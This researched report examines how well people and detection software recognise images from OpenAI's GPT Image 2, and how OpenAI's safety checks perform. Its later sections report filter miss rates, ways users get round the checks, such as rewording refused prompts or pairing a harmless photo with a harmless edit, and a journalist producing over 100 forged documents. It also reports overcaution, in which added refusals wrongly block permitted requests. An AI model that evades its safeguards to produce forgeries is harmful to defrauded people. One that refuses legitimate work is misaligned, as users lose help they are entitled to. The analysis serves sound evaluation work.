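| All pictures | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5–6 points |
| Real photographs | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

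On this reading the analysts improved by five or six points, and more on the fakes than on the photographs. The researchers' signal detection analysis, which does average over both groups, also shows an improvement. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance, and the analysts became very slightly more inclined to call a picture AI. The lesson probably helped, and there is no sign that it made them reject more real photographs. But every analyst took the lesson, so some of the gain may come from practice.

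Guo and colleagues gave short lessons, at most a five-minute video and ten practice questions. When 342 participants came back five months later, their accuracy had not declined significantly. But the content had to match the generator. With ChatGPT's faces, only the lesson specific to that generator improved accuracy much, and with Stable Diffusion's, the general lesson reduced it.

The Australian researchers seem to have become more optimistic about training. ANU's February announcement suggested that people can't easily learn to spot AI faces. In June, *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reported a new study from the same university. Researchers trained people to pay attention to six facial characteristics, and some of them reached "near-perfect accuracy".

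Most advice to the public is a list of signs to look for, which is probably the least useful kind. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which written checklists, without example pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. Practice with feedback works better. A good lesson should include real photographs with odd-looking blur or compression, as Kamali and colleagues' lesson did, so that people learn that a defect doesn't prove a picture is fake.

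Matching the lesson to the generator is harder, because viewers seldom know which program might have made a suspicious picture, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's image model twice in the nine months after December 2025. Content moderators and claims handlers could take a new five-minute lesson after each release, but the general public probably wouldn't.

### How far this carries over to GPT Image 2

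The closest thing to a test of GPT Image 2 is PhotoWorkout's web quiz *Real or AI?*, which shows ten pairs, each with one photograph and one image that gpt-image-2 made from a description of the scene. Five members of the site's staff averaged 7.4 out of 10, while guessing would average 5. They had the most trouble with clean compositions, such as architectural lines or a simple subject on a plain background, and the least with hands, the edges of hair and close-ups of animals' eyes.

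The 74% score represents 37 correct answers out of 50, from people who work for a photography site, on pictures the site chose. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. Choosing between two pictures is also usually easier than judging one alone. In the same format, untrained participants in the study by Guo and colleagues scored about 85% on ChatGPT's faces. The lower score here is consistent with GPT Image 2 being harder to recognise, but it is far too little evidence to establish that.

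Other press quizzes are useful mainly for readers to test themselves, because the journalists who make them have an incentive to choose pictures that will surprise people. TechRadar's *Think you can spot a ChatGPT image?*, from 17 September 2026, tests readers on Images 2.5. CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, from July, quotes an expert who says that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared from AI images.

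In the controlled studies, untrained people judged portraits from ChatGPT's 2025 generators correctly about 80% of the time. GPT Image 2 probably lowers that figure, but no one knows by how much. When Guo and colleagues examined 100 of the ChatGPT faces, they found no malformed teeth, eyes or glasses. The most common giveaway was an idealised style, present in more than half, and OpenAI is trying to get rid of that look.

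People's accuracy has less room to fall on damaged goods, street scenes and other pictures without a prominent face. It was already close to 50% on the best generators in the legal-evidence study, and GPT Image 2 is newer than any of those six.

All of these participants knew that some pictures were fake and that they had to find them. A customer service worker going through a hundred complaints has no such warning, so laboratory scores probably overstate how well people do in everyday situations. However, that worker can also look up the order, ask for another photograph or have the parcel sent back.

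## How well detection software recognises the images

Newsrooms and complaints desks can use software to check every picture they receive, which their staff don't have time to do. How well it works depends heavily on the program and the picture. In one test, five detectors caught between 8% and 81% of the same GPT Image 2 fakes, and the best detector caught almost none after the researchers compressed the files.

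OpenAI's own public checker reads the marks that the company places in its images instead of judging how the images look.

### What the programs measure

A detector calculates a score for each picture and labels it fake if the score is above a threshold, usually the midpoint of the scale. Detectors differ mainly in how they calculate the score. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five published detectors that use quite different methods.

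NPR, short for "neighbouring pixel relationships", looks for traces of enlargement. Many generators first produce a picture in a compact form and then enlarge it to full size. The missing pixels are calculated from the existing ones, so neighbouring pixels are related in regular ways. NPR measures these relations regardless of what the picture shows.

Two other detectors, FreqNet and SPAI, analyse a picture's frequencies, the wave patterns that combine to form it. These range from the slow change of brightness across a sky to the rapid alternation of light and dark in woven cloth. Image generators tend to get the mixture slightly wrong. FreqNet learns from examples which mixtures are typical of fakes, while SPAI learns only from real pictures. During training, SPAI fills in frequencies that its developers have removed, and it later flags pictures as suspicious if their frequencies don't fit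 the pattern it has learned.

UnivFD starts from a large vision model, a network already trained on a huge number of pictures to recognise their content. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and UnivFD adds a simple classifier that sorts these lists into real and fake. CNNSpot, which uses the oldest method, is a network trained on real pictures and fakes from a single generator. It learned the differences between them without being told what to look for.

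People can also upload the picture to a general AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and ask whether AI made it. These models usually have no special training for the task, but they can read text in the picture and detect problems such as an impossible date, which the NPR detector would miss.

### Why new generators cause trouble

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the real pictures in its training examples, and some of that may apply only to the generators that made the fakes. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) write in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that the trace a generator leaves depends on its learned parameters and on how it produces each picture. The trace therefore changes with every release.

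The paper's results for RINE, a detector that uses features from a vision model, are an extreme example. They are given as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 50%. RINE reached 93% on images from GigaGAN, a generator from 2023, but only 29% on images from GPT Image 2, which means it tended to rate OpenAI's fakes as more authentic than real photographs.

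A detector can also learn to rely on differences that have nothing to do with AI. If all the fakes in its training set are square and most of the photographs aren't, it may learn to recognise squares. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts from a collection of 1.43 million real and generated images. They made every fake from a description of a real photograph and put the fakes and photographs through the same quality filters. The detector RINE had an AUC of 97% on GenImage, an older test set, but 55% on the hardest images in this collection.

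Retraining on newer images helps some detectors but not others. Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained several on a dataset whose fake images came almost entirely from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. RINE's AUC on GPT Image 2 rose from 29% to 75%, while SPAI's fell from 64% to 62%.

Some generators are harder to detect than others for reasons besides being unfamiliar to the detector. When Gushchin and colleagues trained detectors on their own collection, the average AUC was about the same for generators that had appeared in training as for those that hadn't (86% and 87% in one comparison, 87% and 85% in another).

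Companies that sell or use detectors can keep retraining them. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes a training cycle in which an AI agent examines the detector's mistakes, identifies the kinds of forgery it missed and generates more examples of them for the next round. The training set has reached 12.5 million images. The team reports the best results of any detector on GPT Image 2, but its test contains only 71 images, so one image changes the score by more than a percentage point.

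### Receipts, tables and screenshots

*TextRich*, the largest test devoted to GPT Image 2, has 12,095 text-rich images in six categories: receipts, tables, app screenshots, infographics, academic posters and commercial posters. About half are real images from public collections. To make the fakes, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts based on general characteristics of the real images, such as layout and style, without copying any particular document. They used all five detectors as their developers had released them.

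| Detector | What it measures | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Relations between neighbouring pixels | 81.2% | 3.2% |
| FreqNet | Frequencies typical of fakes | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| SPAI | Departure from the frequencies of real pictures | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| CNNSpot | Differences learned from one older generator | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| UnivFD | Features from a large vision model | 7.9% | 6.4% |

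Four of the detectors rarely flagged real images as fake, mainly because they rarely flagged anything. UnivFD flagged fakes barely more often than real documents, so its results are close to worthless here.

NPR did far better, catching 81% of the fakes on average, but it caught almost none of the 1,000 fake tables. It must therefore have caught about 97% of the others. CNNSpot did badly on most categories but caught more than 62% of the tables. A company could run both programs to catch more fakes, but it would also get slightly more false alarms.

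Compression is the more serious weakness. When Wang and colleagues saved the images as moderately compressed JPEG files, NPR's recall fell to nearly zero in all six categories. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, and many websites and apps compress pictures automatically. A customer's photo of a real receipt and a generated image of a false one may both have lost the detail NPR relies on.

It is also somewhat unclear what NPR detected. All the fakes were PNG files, which keep every pixel intact, while some of the real images were JPEGs, so NPR may partly have been detecting the difference in compression. Wang and colleagues credit the traces of enlargement. They may be right, but strong blurring should also have damaged those traces, and it barely changed the accuracy. Whatever the explanation, the 81% applies to files in their original state.

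### Natural, structured and mixed pictures

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) avoids the problem with file formats. The dataset contains 726 fakes from GPT Image 2, 726 from Google's Nano Banana 2 and an equal number of real images for each. The researchers reduced every picture to the same small size, applied JPEG compression and a slight blur, and saved them all in one format. Some fakes were made from a written prompt alone, some from a description of a real image, and others by editing part of a real image, such as a number on a receipt.

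Four existing detectors had scored between 91% and 98% on two older test sets. Their accuracy was 57% to 83% on images from GPT Image 2 and 72% to 81% on images from Nano Banana 2. Part of this drop may come from compression and blur rather than the new generators.

The benchmark divides images into natural (such as faces and landscapes), structured (such as documents and tables) and mixed (such as news pages and social media posts). The next table shows the detection errors on GPT Image 2. In each cell, the first figure is the false negative rate (the share of fakes missed) and the second is the share of real images wrongly flagged. The second figure follows from the published accuracy and recall because half of the images were real.

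| Detector | Natural | Structured | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 16% / 13% | 14% / 19% | 18% / 24% |
| GAPL | 38% / 21% | 58% / 5% | 20% / 7% |
| IAPL | 26% / 19% | 56% / 10% | 10% / 58% |
| PGC | 41% / 49% | 45% / 11% | 21% / 22% |
| SAP-DSP | 3% / 6% | 19% / 5% | 7% / 8% |

Three of the four existing detectors missed a larger share of fake structured images than of fake natural or mixed ones. GAPL and IAPL missed more than half of the fake documents from GPT Image 2, but only 17% and 5% of those from Nano Banana 2. This is fairly good evidence that fake documents from OpenAI's model are harder to detect, at least for these two programs.

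IAPL missed only 10% of the fake images in the mixed category but wrongly flagged 58% of the real ones. LTD was the most consistent of the four detectors, with error rates between 13% and 24% in every category.

SAP-DSP, the researchers' own detector, analyses texture and structure separately, then calculates how much weight to give each. The structural analysis focuses on features such as the edges of letters and the lines of a table. SAP-DSP had the best overall results, but the researchers had trained it on the other half of the benchmark, which includes images from GPT Image 2. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would detect images from a generator that was not in its training data.

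These percentages are imprecise because half of the images were reserved for training, which left only about 100 to 160 fakes of each type for the test. Zhang and colleagues also report inconsistent results for PGC. They write that it missed 61% of the natural fakes, but their results table implies 41%.

### Photographs and the choice of threshold

A November 2026 comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues used more ordinary pictures. The real images came from five well-known photo collections. The fakes in the main test came from 14 generators, and 474 of them were made with GPT Image 2. Twelve detectors, some of them retrained, classified between 48.6% and 76.4% of the pictures correctly when the fakes came from GPT Image 2.

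The upper figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each comparison used the 474 fakes and 1,000 real photographs. A program that called everything real would have been right about 68% of the time. Four of the twelve detectors scored lower than that, and two others scored less than a percentage point higher.

Accuracy also understates what the better programs can do. The researchers' own detector, FOX, uses features from DINOv3, a vision model trained on pictures without captions. FOX had an accuracy of 76.3% on GPT Image 2, but its AUC was 90.7%. It usually gave the fakes higher scores than the photographs, but the standard threshold was in the wrong place to separate them. A user with a few hundred pictures of known origin could get better results by moving the threshold. They would need to do this again for other generators, since the right threshold may differ.

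Gushchin and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They include GPT Image 2 only in the hardest part of their collection, alongside eight other commercial generators, and don't discuss its results separately. Detectors they had retrained on older generators caught an average of 41.9% of the commercial fakes and wrongly flagged about 16% of real images. One detector, LASTED, caught only 12% of the fakes in the hardest part, despite an AUC of 81% there, because nearly all its scores fell below the threshold for flagging an image. EFFORT, by contrast, flagged more than half of the real images.

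Ordinary processing made the detectors less accurate. The researchers put fakes from open-source generators through chains of compression, resizing, colour changes and similar treatment. On these images, the best detector without retraining had an AUC of 55%, and the best retrained one reached 75%. The researchers did not run this test on images from commercial generators. Processing also made detectors flag more real photographs, so a real photograph that has been shared many times can be mistaken for a fake.

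FOX can also provide a written explanation of its verdict, which a separate language model writes after the detector has decided. The researchers caution that the explanation isn't a full account of the decision. In two of the mistakes they describe, FOX labelled real photographs of a cyclist and a chef as fake, with explanations that mentioned unnaturally smooth skin, but the actual causes were motion blur and a grainy exposure in poor light. An editor who read only the explanation could easily be persuaded that the photographs were fake.

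### AI models as judges

In the portrait experiment, the strongest general AI models beat even people in their twenties. However, the August 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues reports that the models expressed more certainty than their accuracy justified. A natural way to share the work is to let the model decide when it is sure and pass the rest to a person, but if the model is also sure when it is wrong, no person will check its worst mistakes.

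Those pictures were single faces from older generators. Detection results are much poorer for documents made by GPT Image 2. In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to make 600 false notices, receipts, certificates, news pages, charts and chat screenshots, in English and Chinese. They discarded images with obvious flaws, so the set resembles what a careful forger would send. They then tested how well 15 AI models and six dedicated detectors could tell the fakes from 450 real images.

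To compare the programs fairly, the researchers allowed each to flag at most 5% of the real images. They adjusted the threshold of any program that exceeded this limit and counted how many fakes it still caught.

| Program | Type | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Fakes caught within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI | Commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General AI model | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
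| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General AI model | 55.3% | 2.2% | 55.3% |
| AI or Not | Commercial detector | 53.7% | 6.7% | 50.4% |
| Sightengine | Commercial detector | 54.6% | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General AI model | 12.7% | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | General AI model | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | General AI model | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.0% |

All 15 AI models within the limit caught an average of 10.5% of the fakes, and the three open-source detectors caught less than 4% each. Llama had the highest recall in the test, but only because it called nearly every image a fake. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than two of the three commercial detectors, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed almost nine out of ten images made by the company's own image model. Students who judged a sample of the images caught about 60% of the fakes but also called 36% of the real images fake.

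These models date from early 2026, and their successors may well do better. When a model mistook a fake for a real image, its explanation cited the orderly layout in 66% of cases and the familiar look of an app or screenshot in 61%. GPT Image 2 does both well, so they are poor evidence that an image is real. Yang and colleagues note that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

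Wang and colleagues tested another general model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the images in *TextRich*. It caught 59% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 10% of the real images. It caught 85% of the fake receipts but only 7% of the fake tables. It also wrongly flagged a third of the real commercial posters, perhaps because professional design can look as polished as an AI image. NPR fails on tables too, so asking an AI model doesn't solve that problem.

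### What a flag is worth

How likely a flagged picture is to be fake depends partly on how common fakes are, as in the earlier example of the newspaper. If *p* is the share of fakes among the pictures checked, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flagged pictures that are fake = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In *TextRich*, NPR flagged 81.2% of the fake images and 3.2% of the real ones. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 receipts and 5% of them are fake. At those rates, NPR would flag 406 of the 500 fakes and miss 94, and it would also flag 304 of the 9,500 real receipts. Only 57% of the 710 flagged receipts would be fake. In *TextRich* the share was 96%, because half of the images were fake. If only 1% of the insurer's receipts were fake, the share would drop to about 20%.

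The same calculation for other programs, again with 500 fakes among 10,000 pictures, shows how much the false positive rate matters.

| Program and test | Fakes flagged | Real pictures flagged | Share of flagged pictures that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, Yang and colleagues | 376 | 86 | 81% |
| NPR, Wang and colleagues | 406 | 304 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Yang and colleagues | 348 | 380 | 48% |
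| Qwen3.5-27B, Wang and colleagues | 296 | 988 | 23% |
| Average retrained detector on commercial generators, Gushchin and colleagues | 210 | 1,520 | 12% |

Hive AI catches fewer fakes than NPR in this example, but its flags are correct much more often. The tests used different pictures, so the table is not a ranking of the programs. Hive's 0.9% false-positive rate comes from only four mistakes on 450 real images. If its true rate were 2%, which is quite possible with so few errors, about 66% of its flags would be correct.

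A detector whose flags are right 57% of the time can be useful to an insurer. The flagged receipts are more than eleven times as likely to be fake as the average receipt, and staff need to look at 710 documents instead of 10,000. If a false claim costs the insurer $500 on average, a reliable check of each flagged claim is worth paying for if it costs less than about $285. Automatically refusing every flagged claim would deny 304 honest customers their money. The detector also can't establish whether a claim is true, because someone may have used ChatGPT to brighten a photo of real damage, and a fraudster can send a real photograph of somebody else's car.

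A newsroom usually has fewer pictures to check and more to lose from each mistake. Readers may believe a published fake before a correction appears, and wrongly calling a photograph fake discredits a genuine witness. Yang and colleagues advise against accusing a source of fabrication based only on a detector's result. If a detector flags a picture, an editor could ask for the original file, call the photographer or look for other pictures of the scene.

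The absence of a flag deserves even more caution. In the NPR example, 5% of all receipts are fake, compared with about 1% of those that pass the check. This drop depends on the 81% recall, which NPR achieved only on uncompressed files. NPR would flag almost no fakes among pictures compressed by a social network, so a picture that passed would be about as likely to be fake as before the check.

Neither organisation can take its numbers directly from a published benchmark. An insurer could take a few thousand old claims whose photographs its staff have verified and run a detector on the files as customers sent them. That would give it a false positive rate for the kind of pictures it receives. Recall is harder to measure, because the insurer only knows about the fakes it has caught. It could generate test images with the current version of ChatGPT, but would have to repeat this after each new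 release.

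## How OpenAI screens requests and finished images

Unlike a detector, OpenAI sees the prompt, any uploaded photos and the user's account as well as the finished image, and it can block the image before anyone receives it. Its safety stack is a sequence of checks on the prompt, the uploaded photos and the finished image. In OpenAI's own April test, slightly under 1% of the images made from hostile prompts broke its rules and got past every check.

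### The checks in order

OpenAI runs the first check before the image model receives the request. In April, it used classifiers to identify forbidden requests, which ChatGPT then refused. For Images 2.5, OpenAI instead used language models to compare the request with its policies.

A request that passes goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, a separate AI model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules. The model checks the prompt and any uploaded images, and generation stops if either breaks the rules.

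An uploaded photo and a prompt can each be harmless but produce a harmful image together. For example, a photo of a mayor at a desk breaks no rule, and neither does the prompt "put a stack of banknotes on the desk", but the result is a picture that looks like a bribe. In September, OpenAI began analyzing the uploaded image and the prompt together to try to catch malicious edits.

The same reasoning model then checks the finished image, and the user sees the image only if it passes. This check can catch forbidden content that the prompt disguised or that the image model added unprompted.

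OpenAI can also review accounts after it screens requests and images. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated detection, user reports and human reviewers, who may look at flagged content. OpenAI can then warn the user or restrict or close the account, and the user can appeal. Because OpenAI considers past violations, this review could catch someone who keeps rewording a refused request until it goes through, which a check on one image can't do.

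OpenAI also screens all inputs and outputs for biological risk, because a bioweapons expert found that a few of the model's test images, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances.

### Real people and elections

OpenAI used to refuse any request for a picture of a real person. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

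OpenAI changed its policy on images of public figures with the GPT-4o generator in March 2025. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company allowed images of adult public figures, subject to its rules on content such as violence, hate and erotica, and let public figures opt out. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argued that blanket refusals are the easy choice, but that they stop people from making jokes, satire and teaching material, a loss that goes unseen. The opt-out list also spared OpenAI from deciding who was important enough to protect. Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, wondered whether public figures would rush to join it.

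It is unclear whether OpenAI still offers an opt-out. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked to an opt-out form and prohibited editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. But OpenAI's *Terms & policies* does not list that page, and neither 2026 system card mentions an opt-out.

OpenAI's general rules are in its *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November. They forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A cartoon of a president should therefore be acceptable, but a lifelike picture of the president at an invented meeting may not be.

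This rule is harder to enforce than the old blanket ban, which only required the software to recognise the person. It also depends on whether the person agreed and how the user will present the picture, and neither is visible in the image. The ban on fraud has the same weakness, because a fake receipt looks the same whether the user wants to use it as a film prop or to claim a refund.

The political rules are somewhat inconsistent. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "political campaigning" outright, but its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits only "scaled campaign messaging", including images, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It lets campaigns use the tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. Bernard (2026) pointed out the contrast in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

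On 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now draws cartoon-like illustrations when users ask for scenes of election interference or scenes that might discourage people from voting. Satirists can still make their point, and people are unlikely to mistake the result for a photograph. The announcement doesn't cover other invented scenes showing candidates, and later that month NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the new generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

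### Sexual content and minors

OpenAI planned to let verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica. Even that plan excluded explicit pictures, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The company dropped the plan in March 2026. One reason was that ChatGPT made errors more than 10% of the time when predicting users' ages, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

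OpenAI's usage policies ban intimate content made without the consent of the person shown, but pictures that stop short of nudity are harder to police. In December 2025, before Images 2.0, WIRED found in limited tests of mainstream chatbots that simple prompts could turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, according to The Star's *Tech users exploit Google OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025).

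The rules are much stricter for minors. OpenAI forbids any sexual depiction of people under 18 and compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says its staff immediately ban the account and report every case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, even when a user has only requested such material. In November 2026, OpenAI also released a detection tool for other companies, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be able to switch off image generation, according to *Images in ChatGPT*.

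When the GPT-4o generator came out, OpenAI also refused to make any edits to realistic photos of children. To enforce the rule, it used a classifier to sort uploads by whether they showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. OpenAI said it might relax the rule later, and the trading card that Ina Fried made of her child in April 2026 suggests that it may have.

In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the pictures of children but only 78% of the pictures of adults. One in five of its "child" labels was wrong. OpenAI had deliberately set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some adults could not edit their own photos. Such errors are easy to justify for child safety but would be harder to justify for, say, political satire.

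### The April test

To test its safety checks, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and ran them through the model. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which forbidden images its checks would have stopped. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden images in the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 images.

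| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught in total (recall) | 658 (96.1% of forbidden images) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed | 27 (3.9% of forbidden images) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

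The checks missed more than three times as large a share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, yet the final rate is almost the same. The reason is that the final rate depends on two things:

share of all images that are forbidden and missed = share that are forbidden × (1 − recall)

In instant mode, about 220 of every 1,000 images made from hostile prompts are forbidden, and the checks miss 3.9% of those, or roughly nine. In thinking mode, only 67 of every 1,000 are forbidden, and the checks miss 12.5%, or roughly eight.

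Thinking mode makes fewer forbidden images because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture where possible. This probably also explains the lower recall, since blatant requests are presumably the easiest to recognise and change, which would leave the subtle ones for the checks. The prompt check's results support this. It caught 77% of the forbidden images in instant mode but only 48% in thinking mode, including images that both checks caught. The prompts were the same, so if the check received the same text in both modes, a larger share of thinking mode's forbidden images must have come from prompts that looked innocent.

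Using both checks helped because they mostly fail on different images. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of them, or 69%. The prompt check caught 77% of all forbidden pictures, so it did only somewhat worse on the ones the image check missed.

OpenAI's headline figures for "safe output", the share of images that were either harmless or blocked, are 99.1% in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Without any checks, the same prompts would have scored 78.0% and 93.3%, because many of them produced harmless images anyway. Recall is therefore a better measure of how well the checks work, though the safe-output figures are more useful for estimating what a hostile user would receive.

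Even with a failure rate of 0.9%, someone who tried 100 of OpenAI's prompts, picked at random, in instant mode would have a nearly 60% chance of getting at least one forbidden image, unless OpenAI closed the account first. Any one prompt may be much easier or harder to stop than the average. In thinking mode, where prompts were run more than once, a few that repeatedly got past the safeguards could account for many of the 58 misses.

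### The September test

For the release of Images 2.5, OpenAI ran hostile prompts through its new models, Sunburst and Flare, and through Images 2.0 for comparison. The table shows the share of prompts that produced a forbidden image that the checks did not stop.

| Type of prompt | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
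| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

The "Other" category includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, which are the images closest to what people usually mean by deepfakes. OpenAI grouped them with religious satire and attempts to trick the system, so there is no separate figure for them.

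On political prompts, the percentages are consistent with 3 failures out of 282 for Images 2.0, 2 for Flare and 1 for Sunburst. Sunburst's apparent two-thirds reduction in the failure rate is therefore a difference of two pictures, and Flare's improvement is a difference of one.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two systems that receive the same prompts. It counts only the prompts on which the systems' results differ and checks whether these favour one system more than chance would. If all *k* of these prompts favour the same system, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)^*k*. This is 25% for three prompts and about 3% for six, the smallest number that gets below the usual limit of 5%. Images 2.0 failed on only three political prompts, so even a successor that failed on none could not have shown a statistically significant improvement.

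None of the differences in forbidden images shown reached that limit in any category, so the test could not show whether the new models are safer.

There is better evidence for a change earlier in the process. The share of hostile prompts that led to a harmless picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, and both increases were significant. (OpenAI made no allowance for the number of comparisons. With 60 of them, chance alone could produce about three significant results. There were twelve, though they come in linked pairs, since a picture that is harmless from the start needs no blocking.)

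The exception is sexual content, where Images 2.0 and Sunburst gave a harmless picture for only about 10% of prompts, so the checks had to stop nearly all the rest. For Images 2.0, the checks stopped 87.6% of the prompts and missed 2.07%, a recall of about 98%.

Images 2.0's failure rate was 0.9% for its instant mode in the April test and 1.64% in the September test. Only the figures within the September test are comparable with each other, so the higher rate doesn't show that the product became less safe or that OpenAI applied its rules more loosely. OpenAI doesn't say that it used the same prompts in both tests. In September, Images 2.0 failed on 0.36% of prompts about hate and 2.45% of those about wrongdoing, so a set with more prompts about wrongdoing would raise the average even if the system hadn't changed. OpenAI also doesn't say which mode it used for the September comparison, and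 it may have changed the checks since April.

### What the tests leave out

The results apply only to the prompts OpenAI chose. Those prompts may be harder than the ones most rule-breakers would think of, but a forger with time and a particular target may find an approach that the company didn't.

The grader is also an AI model. Ten judgements reduce random errors, but they don't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. If the grader and the safety reasoning model both fail to recognise the same kind of forbidden image, that image can pass the check and then count as harmless in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors, but it publishes no comparison with human judgement for either test.

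The 2025 report gives figures for how often the checks block harmless requests, but neither 2026 report does. On prompts based on outside testers' work, the system let through forbidden content in 4.5% of cases when it relied on the prompt and image checks alone. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced this to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests that the system wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, that share rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. It was 0.7% on another set of prompts, which OpenAI had written to resemble everyday use.

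Without such figures for Images 2.0, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its high recall comes from accurate screening or from refusing many requests. A cautious system may refuse a teacher who wants a picture of a historical massacre, or a newspaper that wants to illustrate an article about fake ballots.

There is also no figure for ordinary use. OpenAI stresses that its hostile prompts don't represent normal traffic, where forbidden requests are presumably much rarer. But at more than 3 billion images a week, even a rate of one forbidden image in a million would mean more than 3,000 a week.

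OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, so outside researchers who test the filters without OpenAI's agreement risk losing their accounts.

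## What outside testers and deceivers produced

When journalists and academics tested OpenAI's filters, GPT Image 2 produced far more false documents and news pages than readers might expect from a miss rate of about 1%. Less is known about how real deceivers have used the model. Fact-checkers traced a few of the best-known fakes of 2026 to OpenAI's tools, but for most of the others, nobody has publicly identified the generator.

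### One reporter's forgeries

Lila Shroff, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, tried the new tool as soon as it came out and published her results the following week. The magazine's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) is report 7174 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI going wrong.

Shroff's false scenes included Donald Trump giving a make-up tutorial on TikTok, the FBI taking Elon Musk away, world leaders in medical emergencies and top American politicians with Nazi paraphernalia. But she found the most realistic fakes mostly had no people in them. With little effort, she made more than 100 fraudulent images, including opioid prescriptions, vaccination cards, tax forms, bank alerts and passports. To make a driving licence, she had ChatGPT edit the sample picture from the website of Washington, D.C.'s licensing office.

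Many of the images contained small mistakes. The handwriting on the prescriptions looked as if someone had written it on a tablet. A shop receipt had the right total for the goods but the wrong sales tax, and the map on an Uber receipt showed a car crossing water where there is no bridge. Whether such mistakes matter depends on who receives the image. An airport scanner would presumably reject the bar code on Shroff's fake boarding pass, but a hotel receptionist who accepts a photo of an ID card has nothing to scan.

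The person making a fake can also miss changes made by the tool. Shroff asked it to put one invented story, about spinach, on a screenshot of the New York Times homepage, and it also replaced a second story with one about groceries. The Atlantic first said the picture contained one made-up story, then corrected the number to two.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Shroff that the company wants to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies, and that the model has several layers of protection specific to images. Shroff concluded that they clearly weren't working very well. That is fair for ordinary documents, since one person got more than 100 of them. But she doesn't say how many requests ChatGPT refused, so we can't calculate a success rate from her test, and she didn't try the forgeries on a bank or a pharmacist. Google's tools also made fraudulent images for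 her, though she thought ChatGPT was better at documents and screenshots.

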